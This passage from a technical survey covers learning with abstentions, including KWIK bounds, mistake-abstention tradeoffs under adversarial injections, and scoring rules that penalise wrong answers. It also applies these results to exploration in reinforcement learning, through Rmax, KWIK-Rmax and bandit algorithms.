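The result also covers a panel of imperfect experts who make yes/no predictions, as long as the best one is wrong at most l times. The learner treats every round as a new input, so each error by the best expert counts as one exception. But the learner needs l, or an upper limit on it, to choose a sufficient budget.

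### A price for each abstention

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) replaces the budget with a loss of 1 for each mistake and a loss of c, between 0 and 1, for each abstention. If c = 0.2, abstaining has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 20%.

The learner chooses among K experts, each with one rule for predicting and another for when to abstain. Regret is the learner's expected total cost minus that of the best expert. Cortes and colleagues don't assume that any expert is accurate. Their algorithm picks experts at random, favoring those with lower estimated costs so far. Over T rounds, its regret is at most

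√(2(c² + 1)T ln K)

With 2,000 experts and c = 0.2, the bound is 398 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round. After a million rounds it is 3,976, or 0.004 per round. The bound limits the total loss, not the number of abstentions. If the best expert abstains on 5% of inputs forever, the learner may too.

The learner sees no label when it abstains, and this can mislead a simple algorithm that compares experts by their average loss. Suppose one expert always answers and another abstains on half of the inputs. If the first expert has done badly on the inputs that the second answers, the learner may prefer the second. It then abstains whenever the second expert does, and never sees the labels that would show that the first expert is accurate on those inputs. Cortes and colleagues designed a second algorithm, for random inputs, that limits this bias. It did better than simpler methods on ten datasets,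 and on most of them it came close to an algorithm that saw every label.

Cortes and colleagues note that if labels arrived every round, KWIK learning would be the special case with an infinite penalty for mistakes and a finite one for abstentions. As the penalty for mistakes grows relative to the penalty for abstentions, a smaller risk of error justifies abstaining, and when the penalty for mistakes is infinite, any possibility of error does.

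The regret bound becomes less useful closer to that limit. If one mistake counts as much as 1,000 abstentions, then c = 0.001, and abstaining on all 10,000 rounds gives a loss of only 10, while the regret bound for 2,000 experts is 390. The bound falls below the loss from always abstaining only after about 15 million rounds. When mistakes are weighted this heavily, a cap on their number gives much more protection in a run of ordinary length.

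### When one mistake is acceptable

Someone who delegates decisions can use the exact counts to weigh mistakes against questions. With a million thresholds, the first permitted mistake saves 998,586 rounds with a mistake or a question in the worst case, the second saves 1,232 and the third 111. If a mistake is as bad as 500 questions, it is best to permit two mistakes. The worst case is then equivalent to 1,179 questions, compared with 1,912 if one mistake is permitted and 1,567 if three are.

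This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. The budget limits the number of mistakes but not which decisions they affect, so an adversary can make the learner err on the most important one. The calculation should therefore treat each mistake as the worst error the learner could make on any input it might receive. If that error would be irreversible and catastrophic, avoiding a million questions doesn't justify allowing even one mistake.

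The direction of the error also matters. Suppose exactly one of a million commands would destroy a database. A learner that never asks and calls every command safe until it is wrong has a mistake bound of 1, but its one mistake is to approve the destructive command. The allergy learner's only mistakes are warnings about harmless meals. A patient might accept ten of those more readily than one harmful meal called safe.

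A budget also works only if the learner receives labels after it answers. Otherwise, the learner can repeat a mistake every time the same input returns. Cautious mistakes are especially likely to go unnoticed. A patient who heeds the warning and skips the meal never discovers that the meal was harmless, so the learner may keep warning against it.

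## Random inputs with hostile ones mixed in

Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help with thresholds on a continuous line when an adversary chooses every input. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, weakened the adversary. In their model, some inputs are random draws from one fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the rest. The learner may abstain on an inserted input without penalty.

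### The injection model

Before the run, the adversary chooses the distribution and a target rule from the hypothesis class. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its choice. It must decide before it sees the random draw that would otherwise appear.
2. The learner sees the input, but not whether it is a random draw (a "clean" input) or an injected one.
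3. The learner answers "yes" or "no", or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

Injected inputs also carry correct labels, so the problem stays realizable. A wrong answer on any input counts as an error, and so does an abstention on a clean input. The adversary may inject any number of inputs, and the learner never finds out which of its abstentions were on clean ones.

Not penalizing abstentions on hostile inputs makes sense when the fallback is acceptable and there is no obligation to serve the attacker well. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. A wrong guess wastes that work. If the processor waits instead, it gives up a possible speed-up, which matters for ordinary programs but not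 for inputs that an attacker designed to cause wrong guesses.

### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the correct label is "yes" for inputs up to some cut-off between 0 and 1, and "no" above it. The largest input labeled "yes" so far is 0.52, and the smallest labeled "no" is 0.55. A learner that works by elimination answers outside this gap, abstains inside it and is never wrong. An adversary can keep injecting inputs into the gap, so there is no KWIK bound, but in this setting those abstentions don't count against the learner.

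Of the first n clean inputs, at most two are the closest to the cut-off on their side, and the learner can abstain on the nth only if it is one of them. Clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the probability of this is at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this probability. Adding up the probabilities for T clean inputs bounds the expected number of needless abstentions at about 2 ln T, or about 28 in a million inputs and 42 in a billion.

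This learner needs labels only when it abstains, so it also works under the KWIK feedback rule. It doesn't need to know the distribution either.

### Classes that require some mistakes

Elimination succeeds here because thresholds have a star number of 2. Intervals have an infinite star number, since any one of arbitrarily many points could be the only "yes". If the true interval is so short that random draws almost never land in it, each new input could be the first "yes", so a learner that must never be wrong abstains on all of them.

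Goel and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this by risking a few mistakes. When a new input lies between two earlier ones with the same label, the learner gives that label, and otherwise it abstains. If the "yes" region consists of up to d intervals, each mistake reveals an interval, or a gap between intervals, that the learner had missed. The learner makes at most d mistakes, and its needless abstentions grow only as d ln T.

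For other classes, the learner needs a general measure of how much remains uncertain. Let ρₖ(V) be the probability that the version space V can still label k fresh random draws in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, this probability is zero for every k above d. When the learner knows the distribution, it can calculate these probabilities. Goel and colleagues used them one at a time, starting with k = d, and proved bounds of d² ln T expected mistakes and 6d expected needless abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues combined them into one number:

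Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V)

Here ρ₀ is 1 as long as some hypothesis remains, and β is a weight set in advance. For each input, the learner calculates what Θ would be after a "yes" and after a "no". If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

- **Mistakes.** A wrong answer leaves the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.
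- **Needless abstentions.** If the learner abstains, the two values add up to more than 1.5Θ. The excess over Θ can come only from sets of draws that V can label in every way together with the new input. If that input is clean, it and k other draws make k + 1 random draws, which have β times as much weight in Θ. The average excess is therefore at most Θ/β, and an excess above Θ/2 has probability at most 2/β.

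With β = T, the expected number of needless abstentions is at most two, and the number of mistakes grows as d ln T. The learner updates the version space only after a mistake, so it doesn't need labels when it abstains.

For thresholds, Θ is 1 + βg, where g is the probability that a random draw lands in the gap. A new input splits the gap in two, and the two possible new values of Θ can both exceed three quarters of the current value only if g is below 1/β. With a million rounds and β set to a million, the learner keeps guessing until g falls below one in a million. It makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, less than one needless abstention. Elimination makes no mistakes and about 28 needless abstentions, so it is the better method for thresholds unless mistakes matter little. But the method based on Θ works for every class with a finite VC dimension.

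### When the distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't safely estimate these probabilities from past inputs. It might, for example, compute the share of past inputs whose labels can't be deduced from the other labels. If all inputs were random, that share would indicate how often a new input is uncertain. But if an adversary injects a thousand copies of one input, each copy's label can be deduced from the others, so the share falls even though the learner has learned nothing new.

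Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, because of this ignorance, every learner must expect mistakes and needless abstentions totaling order √T on some classes of VC dimension 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a large tree, and each rule answers "yes" along one path from the root to a leaf. For a million rounds, the construction works roughly like this.

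1. The adversary picks a hidden path at random in a tree where every node has 1,000 children.
2. It divides the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and exactly one of those children is a "yes". The next block moves one level down.
3. It picks one block at random to be the clean one. All the other blocks are injected, but they look exactly the same to the learner.

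Until a block's "yes" child appears, each new child has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being it, so answering "no" carries that risk of a mistake. Abstaining has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being needless, because the current block may be the clean one. In over a third of the blocks, the "yes" child never appears. Whatever the learner does, the expected total of mistakes and needless abstentions over the run is on the order of 1,000.

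Changing the shape of the tree gives a general trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions. With b children per node and L blocks, where bL = T, an answer is wrong with probability about 1/b, and an abstention is needless with probability 1/L. Yu and Blanchard proved that for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any learner to make either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions in expectation.

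### How AbstainBoost works

Yu and Blanchard also gave AbstainBoost, the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown, provided that the adversary is oblivious. The algorithm tries every guess about which inputs are clean.

1. It takes every set of rounds up to a certain size, with every possible assignment of labels, and creates a "weak learner" for each combination. The weak learner treats its set as a clean sample.
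2. Each weak learner estimates the probabilities ρₖ from its sample. It splits the sample into groups, makes an estimate from each and takes the median. It then runs a version of the algorithm for known distributions.
3. One weak learner has the right set by construction. It makes only about d² ln T mistakes and few needless abstentions, but AbstainBoost doesn't know which one it is.
4. AbstainBoost silences any weak learner that has made too many mistakes. It also ignores the first s predictions of each of the others. A weak learner that predicts far more often than its permitted number of mistakes must be right most of the time, so the majority of those that remain is usually right.
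5. If at least half of all weak learners still make a prediction, AbstainBoost follows their majority. If not, it repeats the procedure with a minimum of a quarter, then an eighth and so on. It abstains only when no predictions are left.

The good weak learner loses at most s predictions at each level, which limits the extra abstentions. A larger s means fewer mistakes and more abstentions. For any α from 0 to 1/3, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, ignoring logarithmic factors, d²T^(1−α) needless abstentions. At α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4).

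This result shows what is possible, but it doesn't provide a practical program. A run of only 100 rounds has 17 trillion sets of ten rounds, even before labels are assigned.

### Closing the gap

A bound of T^(3α) mistakes is well above the lower bound of T^α. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reached the lower bound against oblivious adversaries without guessing which inputs are clean. Their learner looks for sets of past inputs that could still take every combination of labels, given the labels of all the other inputs. Each such set of size k adds β^k to a total, which replaces Θ in the decision rule. Repeated inputs can't dilute this quantity because it is a total, not a share.

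Each new input multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, and it never falls below 1. Mistakes can therefore make up at most a fraction of about 3.5β of the rounds. The argument used for thresholds also bounds needless abstentions. In any history, at most about 2d/β inputs would have made the learner abstain had they come last, and the latest clean input is equally likely to be any of the clean ones.

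With a VC dimension of 1, a million rounds and β = 0.001, these formulas give bounds of 3,462 mistakes and about 14,500 expected needless abstentions. A refined version removes a logarithmic factor by giving older inputs more weight. Its bounds are of order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) needless abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues extended the tree construction to show that no learner can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor for every class of VC dimension d. The smallest possible total of mistakes and needless abstentions is of order √(dT).

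The argument about reordering fails if the adversary is adaptive, because the adversary could inject different inputs if the clean ones came in a different order. Researchers have bounds for this case only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. Edelman and Goel showed that in the plane a learner can keep the total to about T^(2/3). They contrast this with an older result that learners that must always predict can't withstand an attacker who adds correctly labeled points near a chosen target. In the injection model, an attacker who uses many points to spoil the prediction on one clean input causes only one error, if the learner handles the injected points correctly.

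For linear classifiers in p dimensions, AbstainBoost makes at most about p^4.67 · T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T rounds. This bound is weak at realistic sizes. With ten dimensions and α = 1/4, it is lower than T only if T exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁸, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Labels that fit no rule

Montasser dropped the assumption that the labels follow a rule in the class. In this agnostic version, the adversary chooses all labels freely, and the learner must not make many more mistakes than the best rule in the class.

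The method uses brackets, pairs of rules that enclose another rule. For a threshold at 0.53, one rule might answer "yes" up to 0.52 and the other up to 0.55. An "expert" based on this pair answers where the two agree and abstains between 0.52 and 0.55. It never makes more mistakes than the enclosed rule, even if the labels are arbitrary, because it either gives the same answer as that rule or abstains.

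The learner divides the run into blocks and abstains throughout the first. At the start of each later block, it builds a collection of brackets so that every rule in the class lies inside at least one bracket and the two sides of each bracket agree on every past input. This agreement covers the past clean inputs without the learner having to identify them, so the two sides will rarely disagree on a new clean input if the rules that form the brackets have a finite VC dimension. Within these later blocks, the learner picks an expert at random for each input, favoring those with fewer mistakes.

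With α = 1/3, both the excess mistakes and the needless abstentions are of order T^(2/3), apart from factors that depend on the class. In a million rounds, that is about 10,000 of each. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, it makes 10,000 mistakes and the learner may make about 20,000. AbstainBoost is unsuitable here because it would multiply the best rule's mistakes by a large factor instead of adding to them.

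The method also handles adaptive adversaries and covers neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It doesn't cover every class of finite VC dimension, since some need far too many brackets. When the labels follow a linear classifier, its bounds depend much less on the number of dimensions than those of the other two.

| Class, with labels that follow a rule | Adversary | Result | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
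|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension d | Oblivious | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3α) | d²T^(1−α) |
| VC dimension d | Oblivious | Blanchard and colleagues | T^α | dT^(1−α) |
| Linear, p dimensions | Adaptive | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3α) | p^4.67 · T^(1−α) |
| Linear, p dimensions | Adaptive | Blanchard and colleagues | T^α + p⁵ | p⁵T^(1−α) |
| Linear, p dimensions | Adaptive | Montasser | pT^α | T^(1−α) + p² |

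The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and the distribution is unknown in every row.

### Why these are not KWIK bounds

All these guarantees weaken as the run length T grows. When the distribution is known, the expected number of needless abstentions is at most two, but the bound on mistakes still grows with ln T.

A learner that is never wrong cannot avoid even the slow growth for thresholds. If the inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and nobody injects anything, the gap around the cut-off after n inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n but never closes. The learner then abstains about 2 ln T times over T inputs, which eventually exceeds any fixed number.

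The bounds also don't count abstentions on injected inputs. Suppose an adversary injects 500,000 of a million inputs and places each one in the gap between the nearest "yes" and "no". The elimination learner abstains on all 500,000, and none of these abstentions counts as an error. This may not matter if an abstention triggers a harmless default, but if each one sends a question to a human supervisor, the supervisor has to answer all 500,000.

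### Purely random inputs and a price for wrong answers

Without an adversary, the value of abstaining depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) studied a scoring rule proposed for tests of language models. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. Answering is worthwhile if the answer is correct with probability at least t. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses K = 1/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9, so K = 10.

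The learner sees n random labeled examples and then gets a new random input. Jiang compared the lowest loss a learner can guarantee with and without the option to abstain. Up to t = 0.5, abstaining doesn't help, because guessing "yes" or "no" by coin toss loses K/2 points on average, which is at most 1. Above 0.5, abstaining can reduce the loss by at most a factor of K/2, and the actual reduction depends on the class.

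Learners gain the full factor from abstaining when labels are unrelated to one another. Suppose 300 equally common inputs each have their own yes/no label. After 300 random examples, the next input is new with probability 37%. At t = 0.9, abstaining on new inputs loses 0.37 points on average, while guessing loses 1.84, five times as much. The saving is similar for thresholds. After 999 examples, the next input lands in the gap with probability at most 0.002, so abstaining there loses at most 0.002 points on average. Always answering "yes" in the gap is wrong with probability up to 0.001 and loses up to 0.01 points on average.

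Abstaining helps much less when one answer is nearly always right but any new input might be an exception. If a wrong answer loses 10 points and a new input has a 10% chance of being an exception, giving the usual answer of "no" loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point on average, the same as abstaining. This can happen with both intervals and linear classifiers.

| Class | Greatest reduction in loss from abstaining |
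|---|---|
| Unrelated labels | Exactly K/2 |
| Thresholds, parities | Proportional to K |
| Conjunctions without negation, many examples | Proportional to log K |
| Intervals, boxes, linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, many examples | At most a constant factor |

The VC dimension determines the best achievable loss up to t = 0.5, and the star number determines it when wrong answers are forbidden. Jiang proved that between these two cases, no single number of this kind is enough for all classes, because the right one can change with the number of examples, n. For a fixed class of finite VC dimension, the loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, but unless the class is trivial, no finite number of examples guarantees a loss of zero.

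## Exploration in reinforcement learning

A program that acts in an environment sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out that an untried action is better. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes exploration as taking possibly suboptimal actions now to gather information for better choices later. A KWIK learner's abstentions show where the program still needs to explore.

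### Rmax

Exploration theory usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the program is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward, here between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The highest possible value is therefore V_max = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9.

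Brafman and Tennenholtz published the Rmax algorithm in 2002. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It treats a state-action pair as known after m tries, where m is large enough for accurate estimates. Until then, it models the pair as leading to the highest reward forever. It computes the best policy in this model and follows it.

Suppose a robot can earn 0.2 per step by staying where it is, which has a value of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Three steps away is a door it has never opened. The door has a value of 10 in the robot's model, which is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3 from where the robot stands, so the robot opens it. If the door leads nowhere, the robot learns this after m tries and returns to its old place. If the door were 16 steps away, it would be worth only 1.9, and the robot would never try it. The robot would lose nothing, because even the highest possible reward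 behind the door wouldn't make up for the delay.

### From counts to KWIK learners

Rmax learns about each state-action pair separately, so it can't use what it learns in one state to predict what will happen in another. KWIK-Rmax, Li and colleagues' general version, replaces Rmax's counts with two KWIK learners, one that predicts transitions and one that predicts rewards.

1. The program builds a model of the environment. For every state-action pair on which both learners answer, it uses their predictions.
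2. If either learner abstains on a pair, the model sends that pair to an imaginary state that pays the highest reward forever.
3. A planning algorithm computes a policy that is nearly optimal in this model.
4. The program takes the action that this policy recommends in its current state.
5. It observes the reward and the next state. Any learner that abstained on this pair receives the observation as its label.

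Planning requires predictions for many state-action pairs that the program never visits. Abstentions on those pairs don't count toward the KWIK bound, because no label follows them. The bound limits how often the program takes an action whose result it can't yet predict.

The learners have to be quite accurate, because small errors in the model accumulate over time. If the predicted transition probabilities are off by at most ε_T in total variation and the rewards by at most ε_R, the value of any policy in the model is off by at most

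(ε_R + γV_max ε_T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is 10ε_R + 90ε_T. An error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can therefore change a policy's value by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 10.

### The bound on failures

The usual measure of success is the sample complexity of exploration. It counts the steps at which the program's expected future reward is more than ε below the best that any policy could achieve from the current state. Let B_T and B_R be the KWIK bounds of the two learners. With high probability, the number of such failures is at most

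N = O( (B/(ε(1 − γ)²)) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

where B = B_T + B_R. The transition learner must run at an accuracy of order ε(1 − γ)² and the reward learner at an accuracy of order ε(1 − γ). Like the KWIK bound, N doesn't depend on the length of the run.

The proof rests on three conditions that Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues set out for a related algorithm in *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*. The model must not seriously undervalue the best policy, it must be accurate on known pairs, and the program must visit unknown pairs only a limited number of times. KWIK-Rmax meets the first two because its predictions are accurate on known pairs and it gives all other pairs the highest possible value. The KWIK bounds ensure the third.

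Now consider the next H steps, where H is long enough that later rewards hardly matter. There are two cases.

- The program is unlikely to reach an unknown pair in that time. It then spends nearly all of it where the model is accurate, so it earns about what the model predicts. The model doesn't undervalue the best policy, so the program's policy is nearly optimal.
- The program has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown pair, at least of order ε/V_max. It may perform badly, but each such stretch has that chance of using up one of the B abstentions. After enough stretches, the program has almost certainly used up all of them.

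Multiplying the number of stretches by H gives the formula. For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 690 times B, ignoring constant factors. N is so much larger because the program may need many attempts to reach a particular unknown pair.

In a deterministic environment, a plan to reach an unknown pair always succeeds. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 22 steps away add less than 1 to the value, so for ε = 1 the program fails on at most 22 steps per abstention.

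The program stops learning about a state-action pair once its estimates are accurate enough for the chosen ε, so it may lose up to ε in value indefinitely. To do better, it has to use a smaller ε from the start or restart its learners later.

### Why a mistake bound is not enough

Suppose a program controls 20 switches and receives a reward of 1 whenever they match a hidden conjunction, such as "switch 3 on and switch 8 off". The mistake-bound learner for conjunctions, which makes at most 21 mistakes here, starts by predicting that no setting of the switches gives a reward.

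That prediction gives the planner no reason to change the switches. If the initial setting gives no reward, the program can leave it unchanged forever and never get a reward, even though the learner makes no mistakes. A mistake bound covers only the inputs the learner receives, and here the learner's pessimism prevents it from receiving the inputs that would correct it.

A KWIK learner abstains on untried settings, so the program tries them. But if the conjunction fixes all 20 switches, the program may have to try 2²⁰ − 1 wrong settings before it finds the right one. Any other method could need as many tries, because each wrong setting rules out only itself.

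Exploration can be easy even when the KWIK bound is large. If the hidden rule has no negations and only requires certain switches to be on, a program can turn on all 20 and earn the reward immediately. The KWIK bound for this class is still 2²⁰ − 1. A small KWIK bound is sufficient for efficient exploration but not necessary, since a program may be able to act well without predicting everything.

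A teacher can also make up for a large KWIK bound. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that one demonstration is enough for a program to open a combination lock that might take it 2ⁿ steps on its own. Their program's learners may abstain and may also make a limited number of mistakes. The program explores where its learners abstain and relies on their predictions elsewhere.

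Before each attempt, the program reports how much reward it predicts it will earn. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this prediction is clearly less than the teacher's policy would earn. If the program predicts too much, acting will reveal the error. If it predicts too little, it may never try the right action, so it needs a demonstration. The number of demonstrations therefore depends only on the program's pessimistic mistakes.

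In a simulated world of blocks, each action had a conjunction of preconditions. When all of them held, the action succeeded either 80% or 20% of the time. The program needed demonstrations only to learn the preconditions, and it learned the success rates by experimenting.

### Finite, factored and linear environments

For an environment with S states and A actions, the transition learner can treat each state-action pair as a die with S sides. There are SA dice, which gives a KWIK bound of order S²A/ε_T², ignoring logarithms. Converting this into a bound on failures gives the bound for the original Rmax, of order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

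The number of states, S, is often far too large for such a bound to be useful. A factored environment describes each state by a list of variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of them. Suppose there are four actions and 20 yes/no variables, and the learner knows which three variables each one depends on. The environment has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, or about 4.2 million state-action pairs. But for each action and variable, the learner needs only a table with one entry for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of three values, which makes 4 × 20 × 8 = 640 entries in total.

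If the environment is deterministic, one observation fills an entry, so the learner abstains at most 640 times. If the rewards are known, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the program fails on at most 22 × 640 = 14,080 steps, although it may never visit most of the states. A learner that treated every state separately could abstain 4.2 million times, and the program could fail on up to 92 million steps.

When transitions are random, each entry is a probability that the learner has to estimate. The errors of the 20 variables can add up, so for ε_T = 0.1 each entry has to be accurate to within 0.005. With an overall failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives 203,007 observations per entry, and therefore at most 130 million abstentions. The actual number of abstentions should be much lower, because every step provides an observation for 20 entries.

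If the learner doesn't know which three variables matter, there are 1,140 possible sets of three. Under the union rule for exact labels, one learner can run for each set, which gives a bound of 1,139 + 1,140 × 8 = 10,259 abstentions per variable and action. The total over all variables and actions is 820,720, about a fifth of the bound for learning every state separately. If transitions are random, the noisy union rule replaces this one.

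In a linear environment, each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of features of the current state and action, plus noise. Walsh and colleagues designed their regression learner to drive Rmax-style exploration in these environments. Strehl and Littman's abstention test depends only on the features, so the learners for different coordinates can all abstain on the same inputs. Adding coordinates therefore doesn't directly multiply the number of abstentions, but each coordinate has to be predicted more accurately.

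| Environment | Order of the KWIK bound for transitions | Example with ε_T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| S states, A actions | S²A/ε_T² | 2²⁰ states, 4 actions: 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| n yes/no variables, each depending on k | n³A2ᵏ/ε_T² | n = 20, k = 3, 4 actions: 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| n coordinates, linear in m features | nm²/ε_T² | n = 3, m = 10: 30,000 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last row assumes Gaussian noise of a fixed size and uses the n²/ε² argument for linear functions against an adaptive adversary.

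### Robots and commuters

Brunskill and colleagues tested an Rmax-style algorithm on problems with continuous states, such as a robot's position. The algorithm assumes that the terrain has a few known types and that each command moves the robot by a fixed average amount on each type, plus Gaussian noise. The learner estimates the average and the noise for each combination of terrain and command. The number of combinations doesn't grow with the size of the area, whereas dividing the area into a fine grid would create thousands of states.

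A LEGO robot had to cross carpet and a surface of rocks set in wax to reach a goal. It could only go forward, turn left or turn right. It received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for leaving the area and −0.01 for each action. An overhead camera tracked its position. In three runs each, the new algorithm and an older grid-based one both learned to collect nearly the best possible reward. The older algorithm's computing time grew with the number of attempts, while the new one's stayed roughly constant.

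In another test, a simulated commuter learned to drive to work. The speeds came from GPS records of 27 cars on an interstate highway, a local highway and small side streets in the Boston area. The commuter earned a reward of 1 for arriving and lost 0.05 per step. From the tenth to the fiftieth trip, the program averaged 0.27 per trip when it modeled the three road types separately and 0.00 when it treated them as one. Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't build a model, averaged −3.25 and needed about 500 trips to arrive consistently.

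A third test, with a deadline for catching a plane, showed why the learner should estimate the noise as well as the average speed. The highway was faster than the side streets but much less predictable. With 70 minutes left, the program learned to take the side streets, which always got it there in time. With 60 minutes left, the side streets were too slow, so it took the highway and arrived on time in just over half of its attempts.

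In all these tests, Brunskill and colleagues chose the number of samples by informal experimentation. The robot's algorithm treated a combination as known after four samples. With constants left out and the noise parameters set to 1, the theoretical formula gives about 79 trillion samples per combination for the robot's three dimensions at γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Brunskill and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too large for many practical applications. The tests support optimistic exploration with a suitable model, but four samples can't provide the accuracy the theorem requires.

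### Choosing articles and advertisements

In a bandit problem, each decision affects only the immediate reward. For example, a website that picks an article for each visitor learns whether that visitor clicks, but its choice doesn't determine who comes next. The website still has to explore, because it never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another article.

In 2010, Yahoo researchers tested a linear method for choosing news articles on the company's front page. For each article, the method estimates the probability of a click from features of the visitor and the article. It then adds a margin for the estimate's uncertainty and shows the article with the highest total. The method uses the same kind of uncertainty measure as KWIK linear regression, but it doesn't abstain.

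The researchers used records of over 33 million events in which Yahoo had shown articles at random. They kept the events in which the random article was the one the method would have chosen, and counted the clicks. The method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features.

In *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning*, Abernethy, Amin and colleagues (2013) gave a general way to turn a KWIK learner into a bandit algorithm, even when there are infinitely many possible visitors and advertisements. For each visitor, an optimization routine searches for the best advertisement by querying the KWIK learner for the expected payoffs of candidates. If the learner abstains on a candidate, the algorithm shows that advertisement and passes the observed payoff to the learner. If it never abstains, the search finishes and the algorithm shows the advertisement it found.

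Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so an abstention can lose at most 1. On other rounds the loss is at most ε. If the learner has a KWIK bound of B, the average regret over T rounds is at most

B/T + ε + δ

Suppose visitors and advertisements have ten features each, and the payoff is a weighted sum of the products of every visitor feature with every advertisement feature, which gives 100 weights. With ε = 0.1, the best finite bound for noisy linear functions is of order 100²/0.1² = 1 million abstentions, so the term B/T takes about 10 million rounds to fall to 0.1. The algorithm can reduce its average regret toward zero by restarting with ever smaller ε and δ, but its exploration then has no finite limit.

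Abernethy and colleagues also proved that a good ordinary predictor can't always replace the KWIK learner. Their example uses a function h that is easy to compute but hard to invert, as in public-key cryptography. In state x, an action a earns the full reward only if h(a) = x. A predictor that receives both x and a can predict the reward by computing h(a) and checking whether it equals x.

A bandit algorithm receives only x and has to find a suitable a, which amounts to inverting h. One special action reveals the answer for the current state, but it earns at most about half the full reward, and the next state is different. The ordinary predictor makes a small error on this action in each new state, but these errors add up slowly enough that its average error tends to zero. A KWIK learner has to abstain whenever it can't predict accurately, and no efficient KWIK learner can keep the number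 of abstentions small.

In a second version of the problem, new advertisements arrive over time. Each gets its own KWIK learner, so the number of abstentions can grow in proportion to the number of advertisements. The average regret still tends to zero if visitors arrive sufficiently faster than advertisements. If there are as many advertisements as visitors, the algorithm may never have time to learn about most of them.

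Abernethy and colleagues simulated this version with ten features per advertisement and ε = 0.1. Over 25,000 rounds, 27 new advertisements arrived, at a decreasing rate. By the end, the algorithm had made an informed choice in over 80% of the rounds and came within ε of the best possible performance. It therefore explored in fewer than 5,000 rounds, or about 185 per new advertisement. The regression learner they used has a proposed bound of order n/ε⁴, which is 100,000 abstentions per advertisement, ignoring constant factors. The simulated inputs were random, which made them much easier than the worst case.

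### When the true environment is not in the class

The main objection to KWIK-Rmax is that its guarantee requires the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. Real environments rarely fit a simple model exactly. In the commuting test, for example, the recorded speeds didn't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the theorem doesn't explain why the program still learned a good route.

Szita and Szepesvári used an agnostic KWIK model, in which some hypothesis in the class must come within a distance D of the truth on every input, but none has to be exactly right. The learner's answers may be off by an amount that depends on D. Szita and Szepesvári proved that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. The resulting policy is nearly optimal except for a loss that comes from the imperfect model and that more data can't remove.

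Elimination still works for finite classes with a small change. Suppose outputs are numbers and labels are exact. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose predictions have been within D of all labels seen so far. If the remaining hypotheses' predictions for a new input span at most 2D, the learner answers with their midpoint. The best hypothesis is at most D from the midpoint and at most D from the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2D. If the predictions span more than 2D, the learner abstains. No label can be within D of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis. The KWIK bound is therefore |H| − 1, as in the realizable case.

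With noisy labels, the learner can compare pairs of hypotheses as it would compare forecasters. It then abstains on the order of (|H|/ε²) ln(|H|/δ) times if its answers are allowed to be off by up to 3D + ε.

If labels can differ from the best function in the class by up to D, requiring a learner's error to stay below 2D can make a finite bound on abstentions impossible. Suppose the class contains only two constant functions, 0 and 2D, and the adversary can present infinitely many inputs. It labels each one D, which is within D of both functions. The next label could always be anything from −D to 3D, so any answer could be off by at least 2D. A learner that must keep its error below 2D therefore has to abstain every time.

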